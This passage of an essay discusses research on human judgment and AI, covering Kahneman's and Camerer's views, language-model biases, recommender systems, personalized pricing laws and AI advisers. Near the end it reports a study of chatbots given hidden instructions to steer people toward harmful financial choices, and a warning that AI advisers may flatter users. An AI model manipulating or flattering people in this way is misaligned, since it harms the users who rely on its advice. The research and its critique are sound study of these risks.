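Camerer suspects that people often learn the wrong thing. He imagines an admissions director who believes that students who play music do well in college. The director admits the drummer of a punk band, who drops out. A learning program would then give "plays music" less weight. The director may instead split the category into drummers and other musicians, and keep trusting the other musicians. Each such split adds a feature and leaves the original belief untested. Another director might blame punk instead of drums. Both would think their judgment had improved, but they would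 now disagree about a punk guitarist.

### Is most error noise?

Kahneman accepted that one can model some human overconfidence as overfitting, but thought the processes behind it are quite different in people and in software. He did not describe those processes in his comment, and psychologists had no agreed account of them either. Harvey (1997) reviewed several theories of overconfidence and judged none adequate. According to one of those theories, a person's confidence goes up and down at random, so many of the moments when it is highest are ones when it happened to go up, and at those moments it tends to be too high.

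People give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and Kahneman argued that most human errors are better viewed as random noise of this kind than as bias. His main evidence was that models of clinicians predict better than the clinicians do. He concluded that algorithms should replace human judgment wherever possible, and that elsewhere people should make their judgment more like an algorithm by imposing rules and discipline.

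Noise can mean disagreement between judges or inconsistency within one judge, and overfitting can explain only the first. Two admissions directors who overfit to different students will disagree, just as two overfitted programs do when they learn from different samples. Kahneman's objection is sound for the second kind of noise, because an ordinary regression, once trained, always gives the same answer for the same case. Overfitting therefore cannot explain why one director, with no new information, rates the same application differently on Monday and Friday.

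But his evidence supports a weaker claim than the one he made. A model of a judge misses some of the variation in the judge's ratings, and only part of what it misses is random. Camerer examined the few studies that had asked judges to rate the same cases twice, and estimated that only about 40 percent of the missed variation was random noise. The rest was consistent, meaning the judge would depart from the formula in the same way the next time. For the judge in the example above, with a consistency of 0.75, the formula misses 44 percent of the variation in the ratings, so random noise would be less than a fifth of the total variation.

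Some of these consistent departures are useful. Camerer cites a study of managers' sales forecasts in which the part that a model could not reproduce correlated at about 0.30 with actual results. Averaging the managers' forecasts with those of a statistical model predicted substantially better than using the model alone.

Dawes's figures support the same conclusion. Imitating the committee with a consistent formula raised the correlation by 0.06, from 0.19 to 0.25. Using better weights raised it by another 0.23. Inconsistency therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the committee's shortfall, and most of it came from consistently weighting the wrong things.

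Kahneman's position is stronger if noise includes disagreement between judges, as it does in *Noise* (2021), his book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Even if each judge applies their own quirks consistently, an applicant's outcome still depends on who reads the file. But overfitting can also produce this kind of disagreement, so broadening the definition of noise to cover more human error makes it weaker evidence against Camerer's view.

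### A program that chooses for you

Kahneman proposed applying the same method to a person's own choices. A program would learn the pattern in someone's choices and then choose for them. He expected it to make better choices than the person because it would be free of noise.

Researchers can check a program that imitates clinicians against what happened to the patients. There is no similar record of the right answers for a person's own choices, so a program that imitates them can only go by what the person usually does. Suppose that someone would be best off saving 15 percent of every paycheck, but saves 5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average squared error is the square of the consistent error plus the variance, or 100 + 9 = 109. A program that always saves 5 percent lowers this only to 100. For someone who averages 14 percent with a standard deviation of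 6 points, the program lowers it from 37 to 1. Such a program therefore greatly helps people whose habits are sound but erratic and does little for people who reliably make the same mistake.

Behavioral economists have spent decades documenting mistakes that people make consistently. If someone distorts probabilities, as prospect theory holds that people do, a program that learned to buy lottery tickets or insurance from that person's choices would repeat the distortion every time. To do better, the program would need evidence of what people want on reflection, as well as what they usually choose. Some variation in choices is also deliberate rather than noise. A person who orders different dishes on different days may like variety, which a program that always ordered the favorite would take away.

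*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) provides a good test of whether a program can learn a person's pattern well enough. It uses data from an earlier study, coauthored by Camerer, in which 1,000 American adults completed 26 lists of choices. In each list, one option becomes steadily more attractive from row to row, and the answer is the row where the person switches from one option to the other. The lists cover eight domains, including known risks, losses, waiting for money, and dividing money with others. Aguiar used TabFM, a Google model trained in advance to fill in missing entries in tables. For each person in the test, Aguiar hid all the choices in one domain and had the model predict them. The model was given the person's other choices and background, along with 100 other people's answers to the hidden list.

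For 100 people set aside for the test, the model's predictions were off by an average of 3.5 rows. Predicting the typical person's answer for everyone was off by 4.3 rows, so the model's error was 17 percent lower. When Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people, the model did worse than predicting the typical answer. The improvement therefore came from something consistent in each person that carries over from one domain to another, as Kahneman's program would require.

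Predictions were much better when the model had to fill in only one list and could see the other 25, some of them closely related. It then came within two rows 70 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for guessing the typical answer. Nearly all of the model's accuracy came from past choices. With only demographic information and test scores, it came within two rows 32 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing the typical answer.

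A program can learn a lot about someone from a long record of similar choices, but much less about how that person will choose in an unfamiliar domain. It also needs other people's answers in that domain. In a harder test without them, the model was barely better than the typical answer. Kahneman claimed that a program's choices would serve people better, but Aguiar measured only whether the model predicted what people chose.

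### Would a robot reason better?

Kahneman saw no reason to set limits on what AI could eventually do, because he thought the brain was a computer made of meat, with "no magic there." He gave no date, so the weaknesses of current systems don't prove him wrong. A novelist planning a love story between two humans and a robot once asked him how the robot would differ from the people. Kahneman answered that it would be better at statistical reasoning, less taken with stories, more emotionally intelligent, and wiser, because it would see problems in a broader frame.

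In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) partly test the first and last of these predictions. They took 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases, put them to 12 language models from four companies, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how much you can learn from a small sample, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk.

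The four main models gave mostly rational answers to between five and ten of the ten belief questions. Progress was rapid, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly rational on two questions and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on all ten. This supports Kahneman's forecast about statistical reasoning, although these well-known questions and their correct answers may well have been in the training data.

The same four models mostly gave the typical human answer, which violates expected utility theory, on three to five of the six preference questions. The newer models were more like people than the older ones. In one question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for another $1,000. In its counterpart, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip that could lose you $1,000. The final amounts are identical, but most people take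 the sure thing in the first case and gamble in the second. Someone who framed the choices broadly enough to add up the totals would choose the same way both times. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did not give mostly rational answers to this or any other preference question, which is evidence against Kahneman's prediction of a wiser robot, at least for models of that generation.

Bini and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. More data and computing power help a model find the statistically correct answer, while training on human feedback may teach it human preferences as well as manners. They did not test this explanation.

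The models' beliefs also showed some bias. In another experiment, the models looked at a chart of a randomly fluctuating series and forecast its next values. When forecasting one step ahead, the large models judged quite accurately how long a high or low value would persist. When forecasting five steps ahead, they expected too much persistence, as people do. Telling them more about how the series worked made even their one-step forecasts more biased, although the same information had made no difference to people.

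All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those of late 2026. The results on beliefs suggest that newer models should reason even better about statistics, but it is less clear that their preferences will be more rational, since the more capable models tested had less rational preferences. It was also hard to correct the models with instructions. Asking them to think like a rational investor increased rational answers by only about 4 percent. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers to the questions on that theory by about 29 percent.

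## Does AI repair people's choices or exploit their weaknesses?

Camerer's third idea is that once firms can predict choices, they could use AI as a "bionic patch" for human limits or as "malware" that exploits them. His example of a patch is the recommender system, which suggests things a person might like. His example of harm is personalized pricing, which charges each customer based on a prediction of what they will pay.

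### Recommendations as a patch

Nobody can know and rank all of the roughly 7,000 titles that Netflix offers in the United States, as the consumer in textbook theory would. Camerer quotes the company's data scientists, who said that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. A recommender system uses the member's past choices and ratings, along with those of many other people, to predict how much the member would enjoy a title they have never heard of. This makes up for people's limited attention and memory, and for their incomplete preferences, since they have no opinion of a film they don't know exists.

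Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much this help adds. They fitted a model of choice to viewing data from two million Netflix users, then simulated what would happen if Netflix chose its recommendations differently.

| Recommendations shown instead | Change in viewing |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
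| Titles chosen by the method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, but choosing the right users matters much more. Users who get a recommendation are more likely to watch the title than average users who don't get one. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51 percent of this difference to tastes the users already had, 42 percent to good targeting and 7 percent to simple exposure.

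Netflix has also tested its improvements directly. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that covered 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to tell who would like something else, and that a better algorithm needs less data. The most obscure titles gained little, because few people would like them best even with perfect matching.

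### What does a click reveal?

More viewing does not prove that people are choosing better. Netflix employed all the researchers on the experiment and most of those on the earlier study. Zielnicki and colleagues rightly decline to make precise claims about the value to users. In both studies' models, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal at the moment of choice, and the viewing data look the same whether that bonus is saved search effort or only the pull of a tempting picture. Suppose that watching a film tonight, including the effort of finding it, is worth 1 point less to a tired viewer than going to bed. A recommendation adds 2 points, so the viewer watches. The viewer ends up 1 point better off than in bed if those points are saved effort, but 1 point worse off if they are only the picture's pull.

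Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms that learn preferences from behavior generally learn people's biases too, as Kahneman's proposed program for making a person's choices would. Greater accuracy doesn't help, because an algorithm that predicts mistakes better may amplify them more, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*.

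Some of the best evidence comes from social media, where researchers can ask people what they think of the posts an algorithm picked for them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed users more emotional posts and more hostility toward the other political side. Users said those posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, which makes it an improvement on counting clicks, but it may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

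### A price for each buyer

Personalized pricing uses the same kind of prediction to set what a person pays. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, and two buyers are willing to pay $10 and $7. The most profitable single price is $7, which both buyers will pay. A seller who knows what each will pay can charge the first buyer $10 and the second $7.

| | One price of $7 | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
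| Seller's profit | $10 | $13 |
| Buyers' gain | $3 | $0 |
| Buyers' gain if the product is truly worth $6 to the first buyer | −$1 | −$4 |

In the last row, the first buyer overrates the product, which is the kind of mistake behavioral economics studies. Personal pricing then increases the loss from $1 to $4. The seller doesn't have to know about the mistake or intend to exploit it, because an algorithm that sets prices by predicting what people will pay charges more to people who overrate a product.

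Personal pricing can also let a seller reach buyers for whom a single price would be too high. A third buyer willing to pay $4 would not buy at $7, and lowering the price to $4 for everyone would cut the seller's profit to $6. With personal prices, the seller can charge only the third buyer $4. If the seller slightly underestimates what that buyer would pay, the buyer gets the product for less than they were willing to spend.

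In the best-known field experiment, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service. They offered new customers random prices, trained a machine-learning model to predict how customers with different features would respond, and tested the resulting personal prices on further customers. Personal prices raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price. Customers as a group were worse off, as Camerer had guessed they would be in many industries, but over 60 percent of them benefited. The customers were businesses paying to advertise jobs, so the experiment provides little evidence about shoppers who misjudge what a product is worth to them.

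### Who pays more, and do people mind?

Camerer guessed that personalized pricing would hurt people who buy out of habit or shop carelessly, and help savvy people who learn to look like customers unwilling to pay much. Some anecdotal evidence supports the second guess. In 2025, a San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites quoted lower prices for the same New York rooms when a reporter set the browser's location to Phoenix or the Midwest (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Anyone who knows this can save money. But location is a crude signal, and the test doesn't show that the sites were predicting what each individual would pay.

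Other cases in Smalley's report suggest that a different group loses out, people who are unlikely to walk away. A whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company alleged that its app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a case in which California prosecutors accused it of showing customers in the parking lot prices that differed from those in the store. These are allegations about particular companies, and there is little public evidence of how widespread the practice is. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and major airlines, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

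Camerer also expected people to accept large price differences if the products differ slightly or the firm can explain why the difference is fair, for example by saying it subsidizes people who can't afford the full price. He recalled Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler joking that a restaurant could charge more on Saturday nights if it hired a mariachi band, even if most diners disliked mariachi.

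The joke grew out of a survey that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1986 as *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. One question described a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and so is unlikely to move. The landlord therefore raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Ninety-one percent of respondents called this unfair, whereas 79 percent accepted a grocer charging more for lettuce after the wholesale price rose. Like a pricing algorithm, the landlord used a fact about one customer to predict that they would pay more. The survey supports Camerer's view that reasons matter, but it also shows that most people do not accept such a prediction as a reason for raising the price. It cannot show whether people would get used to personal prices over time, which Camerer thought economists should study.

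### New York's price rules

New York State first tried disclosure. When an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data, the seller must display this notice with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A Pricing*, 2025). The law took effect on November 10, 2025 (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect*, 2025).

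The law exempts insurers, many financial firms, and offers that give existing subscribers a lower price than their contract does. Ride-hailing companies don't have to give a notice if they use a passenger's location only to calculate the fare from the trip's distance and duration. The state attorney general must first send a violator a letter with a deadline for fixing the problem. If the seller doesn't fix it by then, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Sellers don't have to state in the notice which data they used or whether other people pay less, so a shopper who reads it still can't tell whether to look elsewhere.

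In June 2026, the legislature went further, passing a ban on surveillance pricing and sending it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). As of November 19, Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*), so the disclosure rule remained in force. A week earlier, the New York City Council had voted 44 to 5 for its own ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Seattle, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had already enacted bans.

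The bans allow exceptions much like those Camerer's conjecture would suggest. The city's bill allows legitimate and transparent discounts, such as those for students, veterans and members of loyalty programs. An amended version of the state bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), permits discounts for groups that customers say they belong to, and discounts based only on a customer's past purchases from the same seller. The seller must disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them. Penalties would rise to as much as $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

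Clark reports that the Business Council of New York State, which is campaigning against the ban, argues that the ban would stop companies from offering some customers discounts based on their data. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this. The Business Council is at least partly right about the amended Assembly text, under which a store could not lower its price for someone whose browsing suggests a tight budget. The ZipRecruiter result suggests that the loss of such discounts could be substantial, since most customers there gained from personal prices. Lawmakers have to weigh that loss against the larger total loss to customers who paid more, and against the risk that some of them paid more because of their own mistakes.

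### Algorithms that steer choices

A seller who sets personalized prices takes people's preferences as given. An algorithm can exploit people more directly by learning how they choose and then arranging their experience so that they choose what its owner wants.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that an algorithm can learn to steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second algorithm, the adversary, to influence the network's choices, and tested it on real people. In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary tried to steer them toward one of these, the target. It had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 rounds, so neither was better overall, but it could time the rewards based on the person's choices so far.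 For instance, it could put a reward on the other option when the person was about to choose the target, so that they never received it. People chose the target about 70 percent of the time. In another task, where people had to respond to one symbol and ignore another, an adversary that controlled the order of the symbols increased errors by about a quarter.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a contest in which researchers designed schedules of rewards to bias people's choices as strongly as possible. They used either quantitative models of choice or general psychological principles, and the most successful schedule was based on a quantitative model. Accurate models of choice are therefore useful for steering people as well as understanding them, at least in a laboratory task where the designer controls every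 reward.

Conversation gives an algorithm more ways to influence someone. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with a chatbot. Some chatbots had hidden instructions to push a harmful option. In financial decisions, about 60 percent of people shifted toward the harmful option after talking to a manipulative chatbot, compared with 36 percent after talking to a neutral one. Chatbots that were also given a set of psychological tactics were no more effective than those given only the hidden goal.

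The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some systems of this kind since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI that distorts people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits AI that distorts behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's purpose or only its effect, but the system must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that persuades people to hand over their savings could meet that test, but a feed that wastes an hour of their day would be much harder to prosecute. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Charging one customer more than others probably falls outside the bans unless the seller also manipulates or exploits the buyer.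 Separate EU consumer law requires online sellers to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalized a price.

### An adviser instead of a nudge

Ludwig and colleagues propose using AI to help people make the choice they would make on full reflection. They start from a weakness in one of behavioral economics' greatest successes. When employers enroll workers in a retirement plan unless they opt out, savings rise, but a worker may fund those savings by cutting back on takeout, running up expensive credit card debt, or no longer traveling to see aging parents. Whether the worker is better off depends on which of these they do and how much the visits matter to them.

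Let D be the choice a person makes, and D* the choice they would make if they understood the situation, had all the information available at the time and thought it through. Ludwig and colleagues call D* the person's reflective equilibrium, a term they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. The person's error is D − D*, and each approach to helping people rests on a different assumption about this error.

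| Approach | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|
| Leave people alone | Errors are close to zero |
| Nudge everyone the same way | Errors mostly go in one direction |
| Recommend what similar people chose | Errors are random and average out |
| Help each person reflect | Errors differ in size and direction between people and situations |

A default that raises savings helps people who save too little, but it also pushes people facing eviction to save more when they may need to save less. Leaving people alone helps neither group.

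Ludwig and colleagues propose a better approach modeled on Save More Tomorrow, a program in which workers discussed their finances with a consultant. Of these workers, 28 percent agreed to save more immediately, 56 percent committed to save more at their next pay raise, and 16 percent chose no increase. The consultant also adapted the advice to each worker, because the software's standard recommendation was often so high that workers gave up and did nothing. Ludwig and colleagues think AI could offer such help to far more people by explaining options, predicting risks such as job loss, and pointing out common errors in reasoning.

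Ludwig and colleagues also see a language model adviser as protection against sellers. Credit card companies can comply with disclosure rules and still hide the required information where few people look. A language model can restate the terms clearly however the company words them. Ludwig and colleagues demonstrate this with two card offers and a confusing court summons from New York City. Researchers had earlier redesigned that summons, which reduced missed court dates by 7 percentage points. The language model's versions are easier to read, but Ludwig and colleagues did not test whether people who read them choose better.

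Any such test would need a way to recognize D*. They suggest showing a small random sample of users other framings and suggestions, and checking whether those users stick to their decisions. They call this measure imperfect. A stubborn person may keep a bad decision under every framing, and a thoughtful person may change a good decision because a new argument is persuasive.

In *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, Nagaraj (2025) accepts the paper's premise but doubts that reflection at the time of choosing is enough. A person may regret at seventy a decision that passes every test today. Ludwig and colleagues exclude this problem by definition, because they judge a choice only on what the person could have known at the time. Nagaraj also warns that real AI advisers may flatter users by agreeing with whatever they already think, or sound so authoritative that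 users stop reflecting. Even good advice can have a drawback, since people value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they feel the decision was their own. Nagaraj therefore recommends leaving the final decision to the user and adding safeguards such as dissenting explanations and displays of uncertainty.

Nagaraj also tried the idea on two AI agents choosing between a practical car and a luxury one, with one agent set up to be tempted by luxury against its deeper preference. A general nudge toward practicality did not overcome the temptation, but a prompt to reflect on its values did. This is weak evidence for the proposal because the agent's "true" preference was part of the setup, and the prompt appeared only after an agent had picked the luxury car, so its timing hinted at the right answer. An adviser to real people would not know in advance which car was the mistake.
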